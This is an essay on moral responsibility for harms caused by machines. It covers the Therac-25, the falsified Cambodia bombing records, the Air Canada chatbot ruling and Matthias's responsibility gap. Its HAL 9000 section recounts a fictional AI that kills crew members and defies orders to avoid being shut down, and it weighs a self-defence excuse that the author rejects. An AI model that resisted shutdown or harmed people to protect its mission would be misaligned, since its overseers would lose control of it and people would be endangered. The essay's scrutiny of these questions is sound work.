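But relying on a machine is often the responsible thing to do. A pilot flying through cloud trusts her instruments over her own sense of balance because they are more reliable, and she could say so if asked to justify herself. Wiener was criticizing the gadget worshipper, who wants the machine so that he won't have to justify himself. His criticism doesn't apply to people who have tested a machine and will answer for their choice to rely on it. Nobody could test a machine that decides when to start a nuclear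 war, since, as Wiener told the reporter, there were no experts in atomic war.

### Who chose the goal, and who predicted the move

Much of the disagreement between Wiener and Samuel disappears if we separate the question of who chose the machine's goal from the question of who predicted its moves. Samuel was mostly writing about the goal. Wiener was writing about both and did not always distinguish them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he said that a machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants a father's wish for money by having his son die at work so that the employer pays compensation. He compared a learning machine to a genie from a bottle, which is under no obligation to decide as we would. By *God and Golem*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. The two descriptions are consistent if a learning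 machine pursues its goal literally but is free to choose its moves.

Samuel showed that the goal comes from people, so his program had no purpose of its own to be blamed for, and someone can be asked why it had that goal. Samuel assumed this person would be the programmer, which is true of checkers but may not be true of a war game. If a general defines victory and a programmer types in the definition, the general is the first person to ask. The programmer also bears some responsibility if she noticed that the definition ignored what happened to the cities and said nothing.

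In that case, it makes little difference whether anyone predicted the moves. The order in which the machine attacks might surprise everybody, but it disregards the cities because of its scoring rule, which anybody could have read before switching it on. The bottle factory is an even clearer example, because everyone knew that it would make bottles.

Wiener's argument matters more when the goal is sound and the machine still does harm. Suppose the scoring rule gives the cities enormous weight, but the machine practises against a program that always backs down when threatened. It learns to make threats, and when it makes one in a real crisis, the enemy does not back down. Nobody wanted this outcome or could have said in advance what the threat would be. Samuel's reply that the machine was pursuing the goal its programmers gave it is true but beside the point.

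Wiener showed that the designers might be unable to predict such a move or stop it in time. This does not excuse them, because they could have known both things before they started. Wiener noted that armies' war games had always lagged behind real wars, so the people who chose the machine's practice opponent had good reason to doubt that the enemy would behave like it. They deserve blame if they let the machine control real missiles anyway, and so does a commander who accepted it after hearing of the doubt. A designer who has read Wiener's warning has even less excuse, since she can hardly say that she expected to be able to step in. She would have a better excuse, and there might be a responsibility gap, if the machine did a kind of harm that no one could have foreseen. Samuel did not need such an excuse, because his program could do nothing more harmful than win at checkers.

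## Blaming the computer: the Cambodia bombing records and Therac-25

People can lose track of who is to blame even when a machine does not learn. The Pentagon computers that held false records of air raids on Cambodia followed fixed rules, yet people blamed the computers for what their users had done. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses, also followed fixed rules, and its maker went on trusting it after it had begun to injure patients.

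### How the air force hid the bombing

In 1969 and 1970 American B-52s secretly bombed Cambodia, whose neutrality the United States recognised. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* describes how an air force officer, Hal Knight, helped to hide the raids. A courier from the American headquarters in Saigon brought him the real coordinates, which went to the pilots. After each mission Knight burned the papers that showed the real target, then rang an official in Saigon and said, "The ball game is over." False information about the mission went into the Pentagon's computers, which recorded the raid as one inside South Vietnam.

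The Senate Armed Services Committee investigated in the summer of 1973. TIME's *The World* puts the number of unreported missions at 3,630 in 14 months. The committee also released a memorandum from November 1969, which proposed that some B-52s strike Cambodia while others bombed cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos, to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had initialled it, but he insisted that he had authorised a special reporting procedure and not a falsification. According to *This Day In History*, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, also denied knowing that the records were false.

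Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, retold the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In his version, somebody had set the Pentagon's computers to turn genuine reports into false ones, and senior officials believed the results because they came from a computer. Weizenbaum quotes Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complaining that they had become slaves to their computers. Moise's *Vietnam War Bibliography* (2024) lists Moorer among the witnesses at the hearings.

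If Moorer meant this as an excuse, it was a poor one. The computers did what people had arranged for them to do, whether people typed in false targets, according to American Heritage, or altered a program to produce them. An official who read the records and didn't know the secret had a good excuse for believing them, because his colleagues had lied to him. He would have had the same excuse if they had lied in a paper ledger. The people who devised the double reporting knew that the records were false and could have kept true ones, so they meet both of the usual conditions for blame. Knight shares some of the blame because he knew what he was burning, though he also told the Senate about it.

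### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum was more worried about programs that mislead people without anyone having lied. A large program often grows over many years as successive programmers patch it, until nobody can say why it produces the results it does. In a 1972 article quoted in Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" and that no human is any longer responsible for the machine's output, so nobody has any basis for challenging it.

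Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, explains how careful people get into this position. A system that is clear to one group can baffle another. Clerks may use an airline's reservation system every day without difficulty while the analysts who have to modify it cannot follow it. People who use a very complex system often must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Suppose a program recommends 300 loan decisions a day to a bank clerk, who would need an hour to work out each one by hand. She can check perhaps seven. If the bank then calls her the decision-maker, it is asking her to answer for 293 decisions she had no time to make.

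According to Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum thought decision makers do not feel responsible for what such programs decide. That is plausible, but a person can be responsible without feeling it, as Wiener said of the gadget worshipper, who hands decisions to a machine to avoid answering for them. Weizenbaum's 1972 claim that no human *is* responsible is too strong. Rosenberg asks the harder question of whom to hold responsible for a system that has evolved so far that it has no author. One answer is whoever keeps it running. Many old buildings have no single architect, but the owner still has to make sure the roof is safe, and should keep people out if he can't find out whether it is.

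Weizenbaum also argued that computers should not be given some tasks at all. He came to this view through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that parodied a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions. He told the story in the book's introduction, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. His secretary had watched him build ELIZA, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Several psychiatrists saw the program as the beginning of an automatic therapy that might treat several hundred patients an hour. This shocked Weizenbaum, who thought a therapist has to enter into a patient's troubles and come to understand them.

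He concluded that there are things computers ought not to do, even if they can. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that this conclusion rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing requires judgment, which involves emotion and other things that can't be reduced to mathematics.

This argument is separate from the one about programs nobody understands, and better documentation would not answer it. A judge might let a short, clear program set a prison sentence. We would know whom to blame for a mistake, but nobody would have considered the prisoner's case. One objection is that a patient who cannot get a human therapist might be better off with a program than with nothing. Weizenbaum's principle seems more convincing when the person affected is owed a justification from somebody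 who weighed the reasons, as the prisoner is, than when that person mainly needs the right result.

### Von Foerster on the appeal to objectivity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster reached a similar conclusion from within cybernetics. Wiener's generation had mostly studied systems, such as a thermostat and the room it heats, from the outside. Von Foerster's second-order cybernetics counts observers as part of the systems they describe. For example, an engineer who reports that a room is too cold has chosen what temperature counts as cold and where to put the sensor.

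In his Paris lecture *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) separated two kinds of question. The rules of arithmetic settle whether a long number is divisible by two, so nobody has to choose the answer. Other questions have no such rules, and anyone who answers one makes a choice and is responsible for it. He thought people had found ingenious ways to avoid admitting this. In a hierarchy, everybody can say he was told to do it. Politicians say they had no choice. An appeal to objectivity works the same way, because it presents a choice as something the facts determined. His own rule, which Glanville (2003) quotes in *Behaving Well*, was to "act always so as to increase the number of choices".

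Von Foerster's point holds better for what people do with a measurement than for the measurement itself. B-52s did bomb Cambodia, and the records were false no matter who read them, so the Senate needed the ordinary idea of an objective fact to expose the deception. A doctor may reasonably say that the instrument read 200, but a person decided that 200 was safe and that no second instrument was necessary. This applies just as much to a program that everyone understands, unlike Weizenbaum's worry about incomprehensible programs.

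### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine massively overdosed at least six people between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died.

The Therac-25 had two modes. In one, magnets spread out a weak electron beam that treated the patient directly. In the other, a metal target turned a far stronger beam into X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if it came on without the target in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam in that situation. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

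In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and corrected it within a few seconds. The program needed about eight seconds to set the magnets, and it did not register a correction made during that time. One part of the program kept using the old entry while another used the new one, so the strong beam came on without the target. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. A slow typist would never have triggered the fault, so it was most likely to appear with a skilled operator.

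The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him again. He had received roughly a hundred times the intended dose and died five months later. In April the same fault killed a second patient in Tyler. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction at will.

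AECL had already received several warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch. They changed the switch mechanism and claimed that the machine was now 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury, AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused it. After Tyler, the company first told hospitals to disable the cursor key by pulling off its cap and taping down the contacts. The American regulator rejected this as inadequate.

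In January 1987 a different error caused another patient in Yakima to receive an overdose. The program used a number to record whether it still had to check the position of the equipment, and zero meant it did not. The program added one to this number on every pass instead of setting it to one. The number could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the machine skipped the check.

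Leveson and Turner blame the overdoses mainly on software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practices, though operators sometimes made mistakes too. The Tyler operator has a good excuse, because she saw error messages constantly, nearly all of them harmless, and the machine let her continue. The programmer made the kind of mistakes most programmers make. AECL deserves much more of the blame, because it removed the devices that would have caught those mistakes. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its first safety analysis left out the software, although the patients' safety depended almost entirely on it. The figure of 100,000 is a good example of what von Foerster disliked, since it sounds like a measurement but depended on which failures AECL chose to consider. The company's ignorance became harder to excuse with each new injury.

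### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to explain why people so rarely answer for the harm computers do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability she described and revisit them for machine learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, Nissenbaum was concerned mainly with answerability and less with who has to pay.

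The first barrier is the problem of many hands, a phrase the New England Board of Higher Education credits to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. For the Tyler patient to die, a programmer had to make a mistake, an engineer had to leave out the interlock, somebody had to write an uninformative message, and the operator had to press the key. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the death. But this doesn't reduce anyone's blame, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided. If two guards each leave a gate unlocked and a prisoner walks out through both, neither is less careless because the other was careless too.

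Developers put up another barrier when they treat bugs as a fact of nature. Large programs nearly always contain some, but interlocks can keep them from hurting anyone. The older Therac-20 contained the same error as the machine in Tyler and injured nobody, because its interlocks stopped the beam. The inevitability of bugs is therefore a reason to include interlocks, and a very weak excuse for leaving them out. Bugs also don't explain most computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner note that most come from faulty requirements, such as when nobody told the programmers to allow for a situation, rather than from errors in the code.

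Nissenbaum's third barrier is the computer as scapegoat, and Moorer's complaint is an example. Blaming the computer is convincing because it is often the last cause before the harm, and people stop looking for other causes once they have found it.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim full property rights in their programs, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. This fits the Therac-25 less well, since injured patients sued and the cases ended in settlements. But a family can receive a settlement without learning what happened. No government body officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson says in *Medical Devices* that, as a result, only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software.

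Nissenbaum proposed three remedies. One was to separate answerability from liability, so that a company that has paid, and everyone else involved, would still have to explain their actions. She also wanted the profession to agree on a standard of care for writing and testing software, and the makers of defective programs to face strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. The standard of care would probably have helped the patients in Tyler most, because it would have replaced the vague complaint that AECL trusted its software too much with a specific one, that it had skipped a test or safeguard every competent maker uses.

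### Which barriers learning makes worse

When a machine learns, more people shape its behavior, since some collect the training examples, others label them, and users may continue to train it. Perhaps none of them knows what the others contributed.

Learning has a larger effect on the excuse that bugs are unavoidable. The counter error in Yakima was in a particular line of code, which a programmer could find and correct. Suppose a chess robot's trained hand detector misses one hand in a hundred. There may be no faulty line to correct, and the supplier can say, with more justification than AECL had, that some mistakes are unavoidable. But if the supplier has measured that rate and expects the detector to encounter 10,000 hands a year, it has foreseen about a hundred misses. It still has to explain why it released the arm without a limit on its force.

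A machine that has learned its own rule also makes a better scapegoat, because people can say it acted on its own. Whether someone can own a machine without being liable for the harm it does depends more on contracts and law than on how the machine works. But if the machine keeps learning after it is sold, the seller can try to blame the customer for training it badly.

Learning can also destroy evidence. Hager could repeat the Tyler accident because the program had not changed between March and April. If the machine had kept learning, the rule that killed the patient might have been gone by the time he looked for it. A designer can prevent this by saving a copy of the machine's state at every change, along with a record of what it sensed and did. If she doesn't, and someone is hurt, she is to blame for being unable to explain what happened.

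## HAL 9000 and the question whether a machine can be blamed

The Pentagon's computers and the Therac-25 were poor candidates for blame because they could not understand what they were doing to people. A more capable machine might be a better candidate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

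HAL runs the ship on its way to Jupiter. It predicts that a component will fail, and two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, come to doubt the prediction. They shut themselves in a pod, out of HAL's hearing, and decide to disconnect HAL if the part proves sound. But HAL reads their lips through a window, as *Reflecting on Hal-9000* recounts. It kills Poole and three hibernating crewmen. When Bowman, locked outside, tells it to open the doors, it refuses because the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, according to Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* Bowman gets back in and disconnects it.

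### Dennett's test

Dennett (1997), in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, asked whether HAL had committed murder. The MIT Press later published an excerpt as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). Murder requires a guilty mind as well as a killing, but Dennett points out that the law doesn't require remorse or any other feeling, so a cold-blooded killer can still be guilty of murder. Guilt usually depends on what the killer believed and was trying to do, and Dennett thought that many computer programs already had simple versions of beliefs and purposes.

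Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett calls it an intentional system, meaning that we can predict and explain its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. He credits Deep Blue with the win, rather than its designers, because it found the winning moves. In the same way, we credit Kasparov with his wins, rather than the teachers who trained him.

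Yet Deep Blue could not deserve blame for anything, partly because it could only play chess and could not even cheat at that. Dennett also thinks that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. A chess player who notices that she is greedy for pawns and wishes she weren't has such a desire. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had built in that behavior, and it could not examine or revise it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did revise its own weights, but only by a procedure it could not examine.

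HAL appears to pass the test. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, so it recognizes the fault as new to it and does not merely react. It complains that it cannot put a suspicion about the mission out of its mind. It also assures Bowman that it is enthusiastic about the mission. A being that can say this sincerely can also fake it, and Dennett places HAL's assurance somewhere between sincerity and a canned ploy.

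This makes the test hard to apply to a real machine. A chatbot today will write about its own doubts on request, so what it writes is weak evidence. Better evidence would be that the machine can find a bad habit in its own reasoning and correct it when someone gives it a reason to. We can be surer about HAL only because Arthur C. Clarke tells the reader in the novel what HAL is thinking.

Dennett adds that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, though not much, since we blame people who are very bad at imagining how others feel. He expects that a machine would acquire this understanding most easily by growing up in a body among people. But he considers this only a practical requirement, because in principle somebody could write the finished program by hand. So in his view, a machine is not excused just because it was designed.

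### HAL's excuses

Dennett argues that something like HAL could be responsible, then considers whether HAL has an excuse. If a damaged chip or the strain of the mission had upset its emotions, or whatever it had in their place, HAL would be less responsible, as an insane person is. Brainwashing would be another excuse. Dennett thinks training becomes brainwashing when the trainee can no longer think for himself, that is, when reasons and new evidence no longer influence him. The only sign of this in HAL is that it made a mistake although its makers considered it incapable of error. He finds this evidence unconvincing, because a program that saves time by searching only the promising possibilities must sometimes miss the right one.

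Dennett takes self-defence more seriously. Bowman and Poole planned to make HAL unconscious against its will. Dennett calls this assault but not murder, since Bowman only moves HAL's memory units out of its reach. HAL may not have understood that this was reversible, in which case its trainers might be to blame for not telling it. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. Dennett ends by asking what he would do if he thought the mission he had devoted his life to was more important than anything else.

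This defence is much too generous. Poole was at least plotting against HAL, but the three crewmen in hibernation were threatening nobody. Only the importance of the mission could justify killing them, and a human fanatic who kills sleeping colleagues for his cause gets no credit for his devotion. If HAL understood what it was doing, it seems to deserve blame for those three deaths at least.

Blaming HAL would also serve some purpose, because a machine that can respond to reasons might change course if Bowman explained that he could switch it on again, or that the mission was not worth four lives. Deep Blue could not respond to any such appeal, and only its engineers could change how it played.

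But HAL's guilt would not clear the people who sent it. They gave HAL control of the crew's air supply and had it hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. Clarke's novel traces HAL's breakdown to the conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. HAL also had orders to continue the mission alone in the ultimate emergency.

### Accountable without being responsible

Few machines come close to HAL. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an agent without asking whether it has a mind. They call anything an agent if it is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something meets these conditions depends on what the observer can see, which they call the level of abstraction.

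One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. After a loss he removes the beads he drew, and after a win he adds more of the same colours. An observer sees no learning in a single game, but over a tournament sees Menace improve, and at that level it is an agent. It is not an agent to somebody who can look inside the boxes and sees only beads going in and out according to a fixed rule.

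For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a *moral* agent if it can do good or evil. Suppose a human nurse and a machine each care for a patient, and one patient dies while the other recovers. An observer who sees only the carers' behaviour may be unable to tell which was the machine, but can tell which one killed its patient. Floridi and Sanders would call that carer accountable, meaning only that it was the source of the harm. Responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate, also requires the right mental states. They compare such machines to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives without being morally responsible for doing so.

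They define good and bad behaviour by a threshold. For an email filter, this might be:

wrongly sorted messages ÷ all messages ≤ tolerance

A filter that wrongly sorts 30 messages out of 1,000 is a bad agent if the tolerance is 2 per cent. Nobody would scold it. The appropriate response is to modify, disconnect or, in the worst case, delete it. On this view, calling a machine accountable is roughly like filing a good fault report, because it identifies what has to change. This is useful when a program has passed through so many hands that nobody can find a guilty programmer.

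Unfortunately, "accountable" suggests more than this. In ordinary use, an accountable person has to give an account, and the email filter can't explain or justify anything. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* uses the word in this ordinary sense, treating being accountable and being morally responsible as the same thing. If a bank announced that its software was accountable for a wrongly refused loan, its customers would think someone had answered for the mistake, when the bank had only said where it occurred. Somebody also chose the tolerance of 2 per cent and can be asked why.

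Another difficulty is that whether a program counts as an agent depends on the observer. Samuel's program was an agent to its opponents but not to Samuel, who could print out its weights. A company could therefore make its product a moral agent, as far as its customers can tell, by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, but when the purpose is to decide who should answer for a harm, the suitable level is surely one that also includes the company. In 2008 *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* examined whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer of responsibility, a question Floridi and Sanders had not explored deeply. Their definition of an agent does not imply that it could.

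### Makers' intentions, suffering and understanding

The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects to levels that leave people out. In *Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006), she starts from the usual account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause a bodily movement, and the movement affects somebody who can be helped or harmed. She grants that computers meet most of these conditions. Their internal states cause outward events, such as a signal that switches off a life-support machine, and these events can hurt people. But she denies that computers have mental states, and argues that even if they did, they would lack the kind of intention that comes from being free.

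Johnson does not treat computers as morally neutral, because people design them to do certain things and the machines carry those intentions into use. She thinks that when somebody acts with a computer, we should judge the designer, the machine and the user together. This works well for the Therac-25, because any criticism of its cryptic error messages also applies to the company that built it that way. In her view, blaming the machine alone would achieve nothing and would hide the people whose intentions it carried.

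Her argument that no computer could ever be a moral agent is weaker. She says that future computers, however independently they behave, will be products of human decisions and institutions. But children are also products of their parents' decisions and their schools' teaching, and they still become moral agents. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, offers a more specific reason for excusing machines, that their designers have predetermined the beliefs and desires on which they act. This is close to Dennett's excuse of brainwashing. It suits a machine that follows a fixed script, but it is less convincing for one that forms its beliefs from experience and can revise its aims in response to a good argument. Of the machines described so far in this history, only HAL could revise its aims in this way.

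It is more plausible that blame needs someone who can understand it, or once could, than someone who can suffer. Blaming a person partly means telling him that he had good reason to act otherwise. Some philosophers do think that blame needs a subject who can suffer. Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that we cannot punish a machine that is unable to suffer. That seems right if punishment has to hurt, but we blame dead generals for massacres, though nothing we say can hurt them now. A general who had never felt pain or remorse would be no less to blame if he had known what he was ordering. A machine without feelings might be able to understand that it had good reason to act otherwise. Whether it could do so without being conscious is much harder to say, and Dennett's example of HAL doesn't help, because Clarke made HAL conscious.

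### Companies, ships and an airline's chatbot

People hold companies responsible for what they do even though companies feel nothing, which is some reason to think that responsibility doesn't require consciousness. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List tentatively argued that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He also proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

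The comparison between machines and companies is imperfect, because a company contains people. When a newspaper blames a company for a poisoned river, the directors can read the article, feel ashamed and change the policy. A fine costs the shareholders money, which gives them a reason to replace the directors. A machine has nobody inside it to respond, so the machine itself would have to respond to criticism. Blaming a company can also shield the person responsible, since a company that pays a fine may protect the manager who ordered the dumping.

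*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets aside the question of what a machine really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons and can grant separately. A machine might be able to make contracts and suffer legal sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. The paper's main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to sue.

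Leibo and colleagues borrow a solution from maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't turn up to defend the claim and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to compensate the injured party. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or stop its software. They also want personhood to cover duties owed to an AI. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, largely to recognise what people owe to it, and a community might one day feel similar duties to an AI that had taught its children for generations.

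On this view, holding a machine responsible is meant to compensate victims and prevent more harm, whether or not the machine deserves it. That is sensible for an agent that has no owner. But arresting a ship works largely because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back. An agent with $5,000 in its account cannot pay for $2 million of damage, and anyone who copied the software beforehand can start it again. If owners could set up machines with little money as legal persons and avoid their debts, personhood would create the problem it was supposed to solve. A law that required a deposit or insurance before anyone launched such an agent would prevent much of this.

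Air Canada's chatbot had an easily identified owner. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but airline employees later told him that he couldn't. He claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

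In February 2024 the tribunal found for Moffatt. It said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes the tribunal as saying that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The tribunal also thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's information, according to Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

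People often cite the case as one in which a company blamed its AI, but the words "in effect" show that the separate entity was the tribunal's reading of an argument the airline had not explained. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that there was apparently no evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was or who had designed it, so the tribunal did not have to consider a machine that learned. Whether the chatbot learned probably would have made no difference. If an airport clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada could not have escaped liability by arguing that the clerk had used her own judgment.

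### California's law against blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this excuse in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming or killing themselves, according to her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

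Defendants can still present other defences under the law, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or entity was at fault, so they are not liable for everything their AI does. The original bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), did not contain the clause allowing these defences or mention people who modify an AI. The law firm Baker Botts calls the final prohibition "narrow but targeted".

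A law that bars suppliers from blaming the machine may be narrower than it looks. If a chess robot that kept learning after its sale breaks a child's finger, the supplier cannot argue that the robot acted on its own. He can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn, which is nearly the same excuse. If courts ask only whether he could have foreseen some injury of this kind, rather than the particular fracture, the law will have removed most of that excuse.

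Giving machines legal personhood could let manufacturers shift part of the blame to their products. A defendant in California can argue that another "entity" was at fault, and an AI that was a legal person might count as one unless the legislature said otherwise. Suppose a jury awards an injured man $100,000 and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer and 40 per cent to the machine, which has only $1,000. If each party pays only its own share, the man receives $61,000, and the manufacturer pays $40,000 less than it would if it bore all the fault. The legislature could prevent this by making the manufacturer pay whatever the machine cannot.

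## The learning lift and the Mars rover: Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine keeps learning in use, nobody may have enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for what it does. In his view, a supplier who tells a court that his machine acted on its own sometimes has a good excuse.

### The operating manual

One of his examples is a candle. If you use a candle in the normal way and burn down your house, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows how candles behave, so they need no printed instructions, but the manual of a more complicated machine does the same job. It tells the operator what the machine will do, so that she can decide how to use it. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

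1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows what it will do and describes this in the manual.
3. The manual lets the operator predict the machine, so control passes to her, and she accepts responsibility when she switches it on. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
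4. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to people and events that the manufacturer cannot foresee.
5. The manufacturer therefore cannot say in the manual exactly what the machine will do, and the operator cannot predict it either.
6. Neither has enough control, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias did not propose banning such machines. He thought that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis were too complicated for fixed programs, and that few people would be willing to give them up. People would therefore have to find some moral and legal way of dealing with the gap.

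### Four machines

Matthias begins with a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and in a sandstorm the technician fails to see a hole, so the rover falls in. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He then imagines a rover that steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like what it found difficult before. This rover also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that his method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gained on Mars.

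The programmer could not have known about that particular hole. But he and whoever approved the mission could have known that his method, which classifies ground by its appearance, could fail on dangerous ground that looks safe. They presumably accepted the risk because the rover was theirs and there was nobody on Mars to hurt, so the accident, though expensive, wrongs no one.

The lift is a better test, because the mistake harms somebody who had no say in the design. An office tower has lifts that learn from traffic patterns and adjust themselves to keep waiting times short. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer says that the lifts had changed their own settings since he installed them, so he could not have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias adds that the manufacturer might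 be able to prove mathematically that the lifts will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time.

That proof is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 1,000 people use the lifts in a morning and each waits 40 seconds, which makes 40,000 seconds in all. The lifts then find a pattern in which 999 people wait 38 seconds and the executive waits 1,800. The total is now

999 × 38 + 1,800 = 39,762 seconds

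so by the manufacturer's own measure the lifts have improved. Nobody could have predicted which passenger would suffer. But anyone who thought about the measure could have seen that it allows a few people to wait a very long time, and the manufacturer could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Wiener's war game had the same defect, since its scoring rule ignored the cities.

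Matthias also discusses a program that looks for cancer cells in lung tissue samples when no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and knowingly accepted more false alarms, which can cost healthy patients money and greatly distress them. Suppose the program examines 1,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer, and wrongly alarms one healthy person in ten. It will frighten 95 people needlessly. Matthias says the programmer is not to blame if he made the program's limits clear beforehand. That seems right, but the reason is his good justification, not a lack of control. A clinic that operated on those 95 people without a second test would have no such justification. The example also has little to do with learning during use, because the false alarms would occur even if the program stopped learning before its release.

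Finally, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops round the flat and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. The manufacturer may never have thought of galloping, but it let the robot experiment with its walk in homes with children, so it should have asked how fast the robot could go and how hard it could hit someone. The parents had much less reason to ask, since people expect a toy to be safe around children.

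### Why a learning machine makes mistakes

Matthias also argues that mistakes are a necessary part of how some of these machines work. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that bring better results. Suppose a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, and the lifts learn to wait there when they are idle. The following Monday, after the conference has ended, they still wait there while people queue in the lobby. To find out which floor is now best, they have to try some that may turn out to be worse. If they decide 2,000 times a day where an idle lift should wait, and try something new 5 per cent of the time, they carry out 100 experiments a day, many of which will make somebody wait longer.

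Engineers traditionally attributed every error to the programmer, because he could find and correct it. Matthias points out that the creator of a learning machine has to permit some errors so that the machine can improve. He concludes that these errors are a feature of the system and not merely a flaw in the product.

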